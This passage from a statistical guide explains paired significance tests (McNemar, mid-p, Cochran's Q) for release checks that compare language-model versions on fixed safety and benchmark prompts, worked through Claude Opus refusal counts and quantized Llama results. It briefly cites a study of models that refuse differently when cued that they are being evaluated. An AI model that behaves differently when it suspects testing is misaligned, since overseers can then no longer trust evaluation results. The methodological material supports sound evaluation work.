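The asymptotic p-values are too small. For four flips in the same direction, the asymptotic two-sided p-value is 0.046, but four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 12.5% of the time.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows the effect of this minimum. It compared an audio model with human judges on recordings that contained deliberate faults, in 48 comparisons with very few clips each. Only two comparisons were significant in a two-sided exact test, and in both the humans flagged all 8 clips and the model flagged none. In three others the disagreements also favoured one judge, but each comparison had only about five. The paper sensibly treats those three results as underpowered,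 since five disagreements cannot be significant in this test even if they all go the same way.

The same limit applies to a release test. If an update causes four new harmful answers and no fixes, the result is not significant on a one-sided exact test at 5%, even if the frozen set has thousands of prompts. A developer may still have good reason to stop the release, because one detailed answer to a dangerous request can matter more than the p-value. Requiring someone to read every new failure covers the cases where the test has no power.

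### False alarms and power in 9,595 scenarios

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* calculated the five tests' false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios, which combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 probabilities of success, and five strengths of association between the two outcomes in a pair. In every scenario the true rates before and after were equal, so any significant result was a false alarm. Each false alarm rate is the total probability of the tables for which the test rejects at 5%, so the results contain no simulation error.

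| Two-sided test | Mean false alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |
| Asymptotic with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | none | 50 |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | none | 43 |

The values in the last column are for a true difference of 25 percentage points and are averaged over 15 combinations of the other settings. For a difference of 15 points, the mid-p test needs about 104 pairs and the exact test about 113.

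The asymptotic test's type I error rate exceeds 5% fairly often, but never by much. The mid-p test's rate stays within 5% in every case examined, although this isn't guaranteed, and the test needs only about one more pair than the asymptotic test. The exact test guarantees a rate of at most 5% but needs roughly six extra pairs in this example. The paper therefore recommends against using the exact test or the continuity correction in any situation.

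The sample sizes are useful for comparing the tests, but a developer should not use them to plan a prompt set, because power depends heavily on the flip rate. In an example from Fay, 50% of pairs flip one way and 30% the other, a net difference of 20 points. With 100 pairs, the exact two-sided test has only 57% power, because the flips in both directions create so much noise.

These results may also not carry over to language models because the study covers at most 100 pairs, uses only two-sided tests, and calculates power only for differences of 10 points or more. A developer may care about a regression of 2 points on 500 prompts. Outcomes from successive model versions are also more closely associated than the paired outcomes in the study. The study measured association with the odds ratio, which is the product of the two counts of agreeing pairs divided by b × c. An odds ratio of 1 means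 that the two outcomes are unrelated. The study used values up to 10, while the odds ratio in table A is (468 × 18)/(12 × 2) = 351.

For a comparison like table A, suppose an update has made the model neither better nor worse, but each of 500 prompts has a 2.8% chance of flipping, so that about 14 flip on average. At a 5% threshold, the two-sided exact test gives a false alarm about 2.6% of the time and the mid-p test about 4.5%. The one-sided rates are about 2.9% and 4.7%. The pattern from the medical study therefore holds here, including for the one-sided test that a release decision is likely to use.

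Kotawala obtained similar results by simulating pairs of models on 500 questions. Every version of the test had a false alarm rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. For differences that should have given 80% power, the asymptotic and mid-p tests had a median power of 79%, compared with 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests. At that size, using the mid-p test instead of the exact test increases power a little, but a larger prompt set would usually increase it more.

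### The rule of 25 flips

A common rule is to use the exact test when there are fewer than 25 flips and the asymptotic test otherwise. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) justifies this rule by saying that the asymptotic test may raise too many false alarms in small samples. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests language models on their knowledge of MRI scanning, still uses this cutoff. The documentation for *mcnemar*, a function in the Python machine-learning library mlxtend, also recommends the exact test below 25 flips, citing an encyclopedia article.

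The 9,595 scenarios give little support to this reasoning. With 10 to 30 pairs, which nearly always include fewer than 25 flips, the asymptotic test's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in only 3.7% of scenarios and never went above 5.29%. With 65 to 100 pairs, it exceeded 5% in 52% of scenarios. The excesses were small in both groups, but more common in the larger samples, where the rule is more likely to allow the test.

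This is partly because very small samples often contain too few flips for any test to reject. Many of the scenarios also have success probabilities near 0 or 1, where flips are rare, which lowers the average false alarm rates. A tester who knows that there were exactly four flips has reason to distrust the asymptotic p-value, but would do better to replace it with the mid-p value, 0.0625, than to switch entirely to the exact test.

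The versions can still disagree well above 25 flips. Kotawala reports a comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, for a total of 544 flips. The asymptotic and mid-p values are both 0.049 and the exact value is 0.054, a tiny difference that puts them on opposite sides of a strict 5% threshold.

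Changing tests partway can also produce an odd result. With 17 regressions and 7 fixes, there are 24 flips, so the rule requires the exact test, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.064. Adding one regression and one fix keeps the excess of regressions at 10 and slightly weakens the evidence. But there are now 26 flips, so the rule requires the asymptotic test, which gives a p-value of 0.0499. A developer using a 0.05 threshold would approve the first update and block the second.

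*MRI-Eval* avoids this jump by using the continuity correction for 25 or more flips, which keeps its p-values close to the exact ones. In mlxtend's example of a 25-to-15 split, the corrected p-value is 0.155 and the exact value is 0.154. The switch does little harm but has little benefit, since a computer can calculate the exact value even for thousands of flips.

Software defaults are worth checking for the same reason. The Python library statsmodels runs the exact test by default. If the user turns that off, it runs the asymptotic test with the continuity correction. The mlxtend function and R's standard function both apply the correction by default. A developer who wants the mid-p value may therefore have to compute it by subtracting C(n, b)/2ⁿ from the exact two-sided value.

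### Choosing a p-value for a release decision

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the one-sided exact test to check whether a faster or cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. They accept that some readers may consider a one-sided test a limitation, but they chose it because halving the p-value makes it more sensitive to regressions.

The developer gets the smaller p-value without accepting more false alarms. A two-sided test at 5% splits that 5% between apparent regressions and apparent improvements, while the one-sided test uses all of it for regressions. If the update has actually made the model safer, false alarms are even rarer.

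For both medical datasets, a one-sided test removes the disagreement. If the investigators had decided in advance to look only for the direction they observed, the exact p-values would have been 0.035 and 0.026, and even the corrected test would have given p-values below 0.05. One-sided tests can still disagree at other counts. With 8 regressions and 2 fixes, the one-sided exact p-value is 0.055 and the mid-p value is 0.033.

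A one-sided test for regressions cannot flag a surprising improvement. Suppose harmful compliance disappears on 12 prompts and appears on none. The update may have made the model safer, but a broken judge or a filter that blocks nearly everything would give the same counts. A developer who wants to catch such faults needs a two-sided test or a separate check on benign prompts.

The choice between exact and mid-p values depends on which mistake is worse. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues note that researchers often prefer the ordinary p-value in settings such as clinical trials, where the false alarm rate must not exceed the stated level. The exact test meets this requirement for any number of flips, provided the flips are independent. This suits an outside tester who plans to announce that a company's model has become less safe, or a contract that penalises a supplier for a regression, because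 the accused party can fairly ask for a strict limit on false accusations.

In a developer's internal release check, a false alarm delays the release and takes some hours of reading responses, while a missed regression reaches users. The exact test guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm, but it makes a missed regression more likely, so the one-sided mid-p value is a better default. A developer who prefers the exact test can recover some of the lost power by setting a higher threshold, such as 10%, and the probability of a false alarm is still guaranteed not to exceed that threshold. The two-sided mid-p value suits a routine comparison that reports changes in either direction.

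With 7 flips one way and 1 the other, the two-sided p-values range from 0.034 to 0.077, so a developer who chose the version of the test after the run could get a result on either side of 0.05. Publishing both counts, b and c, guards against this. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of when models that read images refuse requests, prints them beside every exact p-value, so readers can calculate the other versions.

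## Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 together: Cochran's Q test

McNemar's test compares two versions at a time, but *RefusalBench* ran three Claude Opus releases on the same prompts. It first tested all three together with Cochran's Q, then tested pairs with McNemar's test. William Cochran published Q in 1950 to check whether several treatments, tried on the same cases, have the same success rate. For language models, Q tests whether k versions run on the same frozen prompt set have the same failure rate.

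### The formula and Cochran's own data

One of Cochran's examples compares four media for growing diphtheria bacteria, each tried on the same 69 cases. PSI AIMS's *Marginal Homogeneity Tests*, a guide to running such tests in the programming language R, reproduces the data:

| Cases | Medium A | Medium B | Medium C | Medium D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | growth | growth | growth | growth |
| 2 | growth | growth | none | growth |
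| 3 | none | growth | growth | growth |
| 1 | none | growth | none | growth |
| 59 | none | none | none | none |
| **Cases with growth** | 6 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

To translate this into a safety test, read each case as a prompt, each medium as a model version and growth as a failure. Let T_j be the number of prompts that version j fails, T the total of these counts over all versions, and S_i the number of versions that fail prompt i. Then:

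Q = k(k − 1) Σ(T_j − T/k)² / Σ S_i(k − S_i)

The numerator grows as the versions' failure counts diverge. If the versions are equally safe, Q approximately follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, provided a condition discussed below holds. The 5% cut-off is 5.99 for three versions, 7.81 for four and 9.49 for five.

In Cochran's data, T is 33 and the average per medium is 8.25. The squared deviations from that average add up to 12.75, and multiplying by 4 × 3 gives a numerator of 153. For the denominator, each of the five cases with growth on three media contributes 3 × 1, and the case with growth on two contributes 2 × 2, for a total of 19. Q is therefore 153/19 = 8.05, with a p-value of 0.045.

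The other 63 cases do not affect Q, because all four media gave the same result in each. Tate and Brown (1970), in *Note on the Cochran Q Test*, say that overlooking this is the most common mistake in secondary accounts of the test.

### Q from the flips between pairs

Q can also be calculated from the regression and fix counts, b and c, of each pair of versions. For any k numbers, the sum of the squared differences between all pairs equals k times the sum of the squared deviations from the average. The difference between two versions' failure counts is b − c for that pair, so kΣ(T_j − T/k)² equals the sum of (b − c)² over all pairs.

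The denominator is the total number of flips. If S_i versions fail a prompt and k − S_i pass it, the prompt is a flip for S_i(k − S_i) pairs. Adding these up over all prompts gives the sum of b + c over all pairs, so:

Q = (k − 1) Σ(b − c)² / Σ(b + c)

With two versions, there is only one pair and k − 1 is 1, so Cochran's Q reduces to McNemar's statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c). *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for SAS statistics software, notes the same simplification.

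The pairwise form makes it possible to check the Opus result, since the published tables give the flips for each pair but not the outcomes for each prompt. Over the 703 matched runs, with b counting new refusals and c counting reversals, they are:

| Older and newer release | b | c | b − c | b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 111 | 113 |
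| Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 111 | 113 |

Q = 2 × (0² + 111² + 111²)/(6 + 113 + 113) = 49,284/232 = 212.43

This matches the published value exactly. Like the run-level McNemar statistic, however, it treats repeated runs of a prompt as independent. By majority vote, the only flips are the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 alone refused:

Q = 2 × (0² + 23² + 23²)/(0 + 23 + 23) = 46

With 2 degrees of freedom, the chi-square p-value is e^(−Q/2), which is about one in ten billion here. On the benign prompts alone, the 21 flips give a Q of 42.

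*Testing the Testers* (2025) has a similar problem with repeated measurements. It compared three platforms for testing voice assistants, using five yes-or-no measures on each of 60 recordings, and reported a Q of 62.85 from 300 observations. A platform that misjudges a recording on one measure may well misjudge it on others, so treating the 300 observations as independent overstates the evidence. Using the recording as the unit could reduce Q by a factor of five at most, to 12.6. That is well above the 5% critical value of 5.99, so the conclusion that the platforms differ in accuracy still holds.

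### Equal failure rates are not enough

The p-value from Cochran's Q test is correct only if the versions' outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the version labels would not change the probability of any pattern of passes and failures. With two versions, equal failure rates are enough, because they make a regression and a fix equally likely. With three or more, every pair of versions must also differ in outcome equally often. Successive releases may well violate this requirement, since a model often has more in common with its immediate predecessor than with one from several releases earlier.

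On each of the 23 flipped prompts in the Opus data, exactly one of the three releases refused. If the outcomes were exchangeable, each release would be equally likely to be the one that refused, and the probability that the same release refused all 23 prompts would be 3/3²³, or one in 31 billion. McNemar's exact two-sided p-value for 23 to 0 is one in 4.2 million. The evidence from Q looks much stronger because Q counts the comparisons with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 separately, although those two releases had the same majority label on all 141 prompts. If Opus 4.6 had been Opus 4.5 under a new name, running it would have added no information about Opus 4.7, but the statistic would still have doubled, from 23 with two releases to 46 with three.

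The doubling is harmless with evidence this strong, but it can cause a false alarm in a closer case. When two of three versions always agree, Q is twice McNemar's statistic for comparing the third version with either of them, so Q passes its 5% cutoff of 5.99 whenever McNemar's statistic passes 3.00. If the failure rates are equal, this happens 8.3% of the time instead of 5%. With nine identical versions and one different one, the false alarm rate is about 17%. Berger and Gold (1973), in *Note on Cochran's Q-Test for the Comparison of Correlated Proportions*, showed that for three proportions the real false alarm rate can exceed the stated one unless the correlations between the outcomes are also equal.

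Vasant Bhapkar's alternative avoids this assumption. It is a Wald test, which estimates from the data how closely each pair of versions agrees. For the Opus runs, most of the calculation is a comparison of Opus 4.7 with the average of the two older releases. For each matched run, let d be Opus 4.7's outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) minus the average outcome of the other two. The sum of d is 111, and the sum of d² follows from the flip counts:

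Σd² = (113 + 113)/2 − 6/4 = 111.5

(Σd)²/Σd² = 111²/111.5 = 110.5

The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 adds 0²/6 = 0. Bhapkar's version measures the variance around the average difference instead of around zero, which raises the statistic to 110.5/(1 − 110.5/703) = 131.1. The test still has 2 degrees of freedom and treats the runs as independent, but its statistic is much closer to McNemar's 109 than to Q's 212.

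The Wald test cannot use the majority labels of all three Opus releases, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never differ and the calculation would divide by zero. The tester would have to drop one of them, which leaves a comparison of two versions. In simulations with four proportions and samples of 50 and 100, the Wald test sometimes behaved quite differently from large-sample theory. Keeping Q but adjusting its cut-off to the correlations in the data worked better in those simulations. Neither Q nor the Wald test is always more powerful.

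### When few prompts flip

The chi-square distribution also approximates Q's distribution poorly when the table is small or sparse. Fahmy and Bellétoile (2017) point this out in *Algorithm 983* and give a fast way to calculate the exact distribution. Safety tests often produce sparse tables because most prompts never change outcome. According to *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012), Tate and Brown considered the approximation good enough for a table with at least 24 entries. Prompts with the same outcome on every version do not affect Q, so it makes sense to count only prompts whose outcome changes. The minimum is then eight such prompts for three versions and six for four.

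Cochran's data just meet this standard, with six varying cases and four media. The dataset is also small enough for an exact permutation test, which keeps the number of growths in each case fixed and considers every way of distributing them among the media. The five cases with a single "none" have four arrangements each, and the case with two has six, so there are 4⁵ × 6 = 6,144 equally likely tables. Of these, 324 have a Q of at least 8.05, so the exact p-value is 0.053. The mid-p value is 0.043. PSI AIMS obtained 0.051 and 0.042 from 10,000 random rearrangements, which is the practical method when there are too many tables to list. The chi-square p-value was 0.045, so the exact p-value is again the only one of the three that is not significant at a strict 5% threshold.

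A permutation test removes the error from the chi-square approximation, but it shuffles the version labels freely, which assumes the versions are exchangeable. It therefore does not correct the inflated false alarm rate that near-identical versions cause.

### Finding the version that changed

A significant Q does not show which version changed or in which direction. If Opus 4.7 had answered 23 prompts that both predecessors refused, Q would also have been 46.

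*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) suggests following a significant Q with McNemar tests on the pairs, using the Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below the original threshold. *RefusalBench* follows this procedure. With three pairs, the threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The p-values for both comparisons with Opus 4.7 are well below it, even by majority vote, while the p-value for Opus 4.5 against Opus 4.6 is above it.

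With exactly three versions, the correction is stricter than necessary, and each pair can be tested at the full 5% once Q is significant, provided that Q's false alarm rate is 5%. If all three versions are equally safe, a false alarm can occur only after Q has rejected, which happens 5% of the time. If only two are equally safe, only one pair can produce a false alarm. This reasoning fails with four versions, because they could form two pairs of equally safe versions and so give two chances of a false alarm.

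The choice of pairs matters more when there are more releases. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten releases requires a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 for each comparison. A developer who only wants to know which update caused a change can plan just the nine comparisons between consecutive releases and use a threshold of 0.0056.

Sometimes Q is significant but none of the pairwise tests are. In Cochran's data, the most lopsided pairs are A against B and A against D, each with four flips in one direction and none in the other. The exact two-sided p-value for each pair is 0.125, which would not be significant even without a correction. The investigator would have some evidence that the media differ but could not tell which one is responsible.

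### Several checkpoints or one planned comparison

Q is most useful when a developer has several candidates and no particular pair in mind. Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. If all ten are equally safe and there are many flips, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. Q tests once whether the checkpoints differ at all. It is also useful to a researcher checking whether safety has changed at all over a release history, although the similarity of neighbouring releases makes a borderline Q harder to trust in that case.

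A developer deciding whether to replace the current model with a new one needs only McNemar's test, because only that comparison matters. Requiring a significant Q first can make the developer miss a regression. Suppose the developer runs five versions and each pair has 14 flips. Four versions fail equally often, while the new one has 11 regressions and 3 fixes against each of the others. McNemar's statistic for the new version against the current one is 8²/14 = 4.57, with a two-sided p-value of 0.033. For all five versions together, Q is 4 × (4 × 8²)/(10 × 14) = 7.31, with a p-value of 0.12. Q gives weaker evidence because the six pairs among the other four versions add flips to its denominator but nothing to its numerator.

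Q also ignores the order of the releases, which makes it a weak test for gradual decline. For example, if three releases have 30 flips between each pair, and each release fails six more prompts than the one before, Q is 2 × (6² + 6² + 12²)/90 = 4.8, with a p-value of 0.09. McNemar's test on the oldest and newest releases gives the same statistic, 12²/30 = 4.8, but its p-value is 0.028 because it has 1 degree of freedom instead of 2. A developer worried about gradual decline should therefore plan that comparison in advance.

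A study can also use both tests for different questions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examined whether language models refuse differently when the prompt suggests that they are being tested. It used 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts, each in English and five Indian languages, with five cues about the setting. For each model and language, the study used Q to check whether refusals varied across the cues, with separate tests for harmful and benign prompts and Holm's correction for the 24 tests in each group. Its main question was whether models behaved differently when told explicitly that they were being evaluated than when given a deployment cue, and it used McNemar's test directly for that comparison.

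## Compressed Llama models at Amazon: when pairing gains power

A compressed copy of a language model answers most questions as the original does, so comparing the two shows how much power pairing can add. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon compared such pairs using the one-sided exact test. They mostly studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and more cheaply. They counted wrong answers as failures rather than unsafe ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

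### Lossless reruns and compressed copies

The main baseline was Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, in its original 16-bit format. The team gave it 25,282 questions from six benchmarks covering reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

They first tested four changes that in theory make no difference: repeating the run with the same command, switching to other serving software, using one chip instead of eight, and using an older type of chip. Small rounding errors still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes. In the plain repeat, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, and all but three of these flips were in mathematics. None of the changes produced a significant loss.

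The team then tested compressed copies of this model and of the larger Llama-3.3 70B. The results for the larger model cover only 20,282 questions because a parsing fault had pushed its mathematics score close to zero. In the table, weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes while answering. The KV cache stores some of these activations for earlier words so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

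| Model and change | b | c | Flip rate | Net change (points) | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain repeat | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, FP8 (8-bit weights and activations) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, KV-FP8 (8-bit KV cache) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | +0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | +1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 70B, KV-FP8 | 453 | 395 | 4.18% | +0.29 | 0.025 |
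| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.18% | +0.61 | 0.00001 |

A significant result doesn't show what caused the drop. When accuracy fell from 57% to 18% for the 70B model with 4-bit weights, the team suspected a bug in the serving software, and a spot check in other software showed a much smaller drop.

Some earlier work treats the flip rate itself as a warning sign. The Amazon team drew two rules of thumb from a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues. A model is suspect if at least 5% of its outcomes flip, or if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points. The first rule would flag the 8B FP8 copy, which gained 11 more answers than it lost, but not the two 70B copies in the table, whose losses are significant. Those two copies have almost the same number of flips, 848 and 847, but one lost a net 58 answers and the other 123. The second rule would not flag either of them or the 8B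 KV-FP8 copy.

The flip rate is more useful for choosing which responses to read than for detecting a net loss, because it adds regressions to fixes, whereas a net loss depends on the difference between them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends a similar statistic for tracking updates. It treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the affected requests, since an update may also change outcomes for the better.

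The FP8 copy could still be slightly worse than the original. With 2,201 flips, the standard error of the net change is 0.19 points, so the data are compatible with a true loss of about 0.3 points.

### The KV-FP8 loss with and without pairing

For the 8B KV-FP8 copy, the paired calculation is:

z = (1,241 − 1,042)/√(1,241 + 1,042) = 199/47.8 = 4.2

An analyst who has only the two accuracy scores, 42.43% and 41.65%, has to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. That gives a z of about 1.8 and a two-sided p-value of 0.07, which is not significant at 5%. A one-sided unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.036, which is significant at 5% but not at 1%. The paired test gives a p-value of about one in 60,000.

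To derive the paired variance, let D be 1 for a regression, −1 for a fix and 0 for a prompt that does not flip. The mean of D is the net change, δ. D² is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the flip rate, f. The variance of D is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

Var(D) = f − δ²

Averaging over N independent prompts divides this variance by N. Under the null hypothesis δ is zero, so the variance of the measured net change is f/N.

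In the unpaired case, each version answers a separate set of N prompts. A pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate r has variance r(1 − r), and the variances of independent measurements add, so the difference between the two failure rates has variance 2r(1 − r)/N.

In the KV-FP8 comparison, the average failure rate r is 58%, so the unpaired variance, 2r(1 − r), is 0.487. That is 5.4 times the paired variance, f, which is 0.090. Without pairing, the team would have needed about 136,000 questions for each version to expect the same z.

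Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gap through covariance, which measures how far two models' scores rise and fall together from one question to the next. Pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance, divided by N. For two versions with the same failure rate, this becomes:

f = 2r(1 − r)(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Pairing therefore gains power exactly when ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, the two variances are equal, and if it is negative, the paired variance is larger. In the KV-FP8 comparison ρ is 0.81.

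Miller calls the reduction "free" because the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models. His worked example understates the reduction. For two models with a correlation of 0.5, he puts it at a third (from 1/6 to 1/9), but his formula gives a half (from 1/6 to 1/12).

Pairing typically seems to halve the variance when different models are compared on ordinary benchmarks. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired variance was usually close to r(1 − r)/N. The gain is much larger for a compressed copy, which shares nearly everything with its original. The gain for a retrained version is probably in between, depending on how much the retraining changed.

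### Safety prompts and rare failures

High agreement on safety prompts does not guarantee that pairing gains power. If two versions each fail 2% of harmful prompts, with no failures in common, they still agree on 96% of the prompts, but their outcomes are slightly negatively correlated because whenever one version fails, the other passes.

Suppose both versions have failure rate r, and a share s of the old version's failures persists in the new one. Fixes then make up r(1 − s) of all prompts. Regressions must make up the same share for the failure rate to stay at r, so the flip rate is 2r(1 − s). Dividing the unpaired variance by the paired one gives:

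2r(1 − r)/[2r(1 − s)] = (1 − r)/(1 − s)

Pairing gains power when s exceeds r, meaning that the new version fails more often on prompts the old version failed than on prompts overall. With a failure rate of 2%, the ratio is 9.8 if nine in ten old failures persist, about 2 if half do, and 0.98 if none do.

The two invented 500-prompt tables show both extremes. In each table, one model fails on 4% of prompts and the other on 6%, an average of 25 failures. Because the rates differ, s here is the number of shared failures divided by that average.

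| | Table A (12 regressions, 2 fixes) | Table B (30 regressions, 20 fixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures, s | 18/25 = 0.72 | 0 |
| Unpaired variance / paired variance | 0.95/0.28 = 3.4 | 0.95/1 = 0.95 |
| Paired z | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Unpaired z | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The unpaired z is the same in both columns because it depends only on the failure rates. Its one-sided p-value is 7.3%, so an unpaired test at 5% would miss the regression in table A. In table B pairing gains nothing, and the unpaired z is slightly higher than the paired z.

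A tester can't know s before the run, but pairing does little harm even in the worst case, when the models share no failures. The paired variance is then 1/(1 − r) times the unpaired variance, or about 2% larger when the failure rate r is 2%. The paired test is also valid whatever the correlation, while an unpaired test on shared prompts uses the wrong variance unless the correlation is zero.

Published safety comparisons do not always provide the counts needed to calculate s. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested whether compressing the KV cache makes models comply with harmful requests. With an 8-bit cache, a Qwen model lost 7.1% of its refusals in one number format and 30.3% in a less precise one. The paper's measure divides lost refusals by the original model's refusals, so it uses b but not c. Losses this large are hard to explain as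 chance, but for a loss of 1% or 2%, a reader would also need the number of gained refusals to tell a regression from the flips that occur even when the same model is rerun.

### How many prompts a test needs

The variance also determines the size of the prompt set. If the true net change is δ, z will on average be about δ√(N/f), with a standard deviation close to 1. The test detects a regression when z exceeds a cut-off, z_α. To do so with the desired power, the average z must lie above the cut-off by a further margin, z_β. Solving for N gives:

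N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × f/δ²

For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. Suppose a developer expects 4% of prompts to flip and wants to detect a rise of 1 percentage point in the failure rate:

N ≈ 6.18 × 0.04/0.01² ≈ 2,500

With that many prompts, the developer would expect about 62 regressions and 37 fixes. The requirement changes quickly with both inputs:

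| Flip rate | Rise of 0.5 points | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,900 | 1,240 | 310 |
| 4% | 9,900 | 2,500 | 620 |
| 10% | 24,700 | 6,200 | 1,550 |

Halving the rise the test must detect quadruples the number of prompts needed. Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest rise an existing set can detect with 80% power. If 4% of prompts flip, that is about 2.2 points for 500 prompts and 3.1 points for the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

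Connor, in *Sample size for testing differences in proportions for the paired-sample design* (1987), gives a more precise version, which uses the variance f − δ² when the regression is real:

N = (z_α√f + z_β√(f − δ²))²/δ²

In the worked case, this changes the number of prompts needed only from 2,473 to 2,471. The difference is larger when nearly all flips go the same way. In an example from Zarathu's R guide, 45% of pairs flip one way and 5% the other, and the simple formula gives 20 pairs while Connor's gives 18. (The guide prints 23, the answer for a two-sided test, although its code sets up a one-sided test.) According to SAS, Connor's formula slightly overestimates the number of pairs, and an older one by Miettinen can slightly underestimate it. Because the exact test is conservative, it needs roughly 200 more prompts in the worked case than these formulas give.

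Connor also notes that the sample size for two independent groups is often a safe overestimate for a paired design. For safety prompts, this is true only if the new version still fails on enough of the prompts that the old version failed. When the two versions fail on different prompts, the sample size for independent groups is slightly too small.

Planning a test is difficult because the developer must guess the flip rate. Kübler and colleagues point out that there is no general answer to how many questions are needed to detect a loss of 0.2 points with 95% power. It would take about 244,000 at the flip rate of their KV-FP8 copy, but only about 35,000 at that of their plain repeat. A developer can take the flip rate from the previous update or a pilot run. Rerunning the unchanged model gives a rough lower limit on the flip rate.

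Miller's sample-size formula has the same structure but separates the variance between questions from the random variation between answers to the same question. He calculates that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, or 727 with the corrected variance from his earlier example.

Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces only the random variation between answers, which Wang found is usually the larger of the two sources of variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and that pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, though, and the Claude Opus refusals hardly varied between runs, so averaging would have helped much less there.

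For averaged outcomes, Kübler and colleagues replace the coin-toss calculation with a permutation test. They compute the difference between the two versions' average scores on each prompt, repeatedly flip the signs of these differences at random, and count how often the total is at least as bad as the observed total. This avoids treating repeated runs as separate prompts.

### Combining results across task groups

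Safety sets usually contain several groups of prompts, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and the developer needs a single decision across all of them. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the groups.

The pooled test adds up b and c over all groups and runs one exact test on the totals. The largest-drop test calculates z for each group and takes the highest. Since the highest of several values tends to be large by luck alone, the test simulates fair coin tosses for every group and finds how often the highest simulated z is at least as large as the real one. Fisher's method combines the groups' one-sided p-values:

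X = −2 Σ ln p_i

If no group has changed, X approximately follows the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per group. Very small p-values make X large.

These are the counts for two compressed copies of the 8B model, one with an 8-bit cache and the other with 8-bit weights but 16-bit activations:

| Benchmark | Questions | 8-bit cache, b and c | 8-bit weights, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
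| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 250, 234 | 79, 83 |
| GPQA (science) | 1,192 | 25, 25 | 17, 4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 541 | 23, 23 | 30, 26 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 448, 347 | 303, 270 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 12,032 | 479, 393 | 138, 163 |
| MuSR (long reasoning) | 756 | 16, 20 | 10, 3 |
| **Pooled p** | | 0.00002 | 0.21 |
| **Largest-drop p** | | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| **Fisher p** | | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

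All three tests detect the loss from the 8-bit cache, which is concentrated in the large mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. Their results differ for the 8-bit weights. The copy with 8-bit weights did worse on GPQA and MuSR, but a gain of 25 answers on MMLU-Pro offsets most of this loss in the pooled total.

The team counts a copy as significantly worse if any of the three p-values is below 5%, so it would flag the 8-bit weights. This rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the team's simulations suggest a lower rate. Dividing the threshold by three would keep the rate at or below 5%. The single p-value of 0.013 is also weak evidence because the team tested 17 variants. Testing on more science questions would show whether the 8-bit weights are worse more reliably than choosing between the three tests.

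In the simulations, the pooled test had the most power when every group got slightly worse, and the largest-drop test had the most when only one group got worse. Fisher's method came between them. Safety groups may be much smaller than these benchmarks, however. For example, ten groups of harmful prompts could change in two ways. In the first scenario, one group has 8 regressions and no fixes, and each of the other nine has 10 regressions and 10 fixes. In the second, each of the ten groups has 12 regressions and 8 fixes.

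| One-sided p-value | One group much worse | All groups slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Largest drop | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| Fisher | 0.42 | 0.12 |

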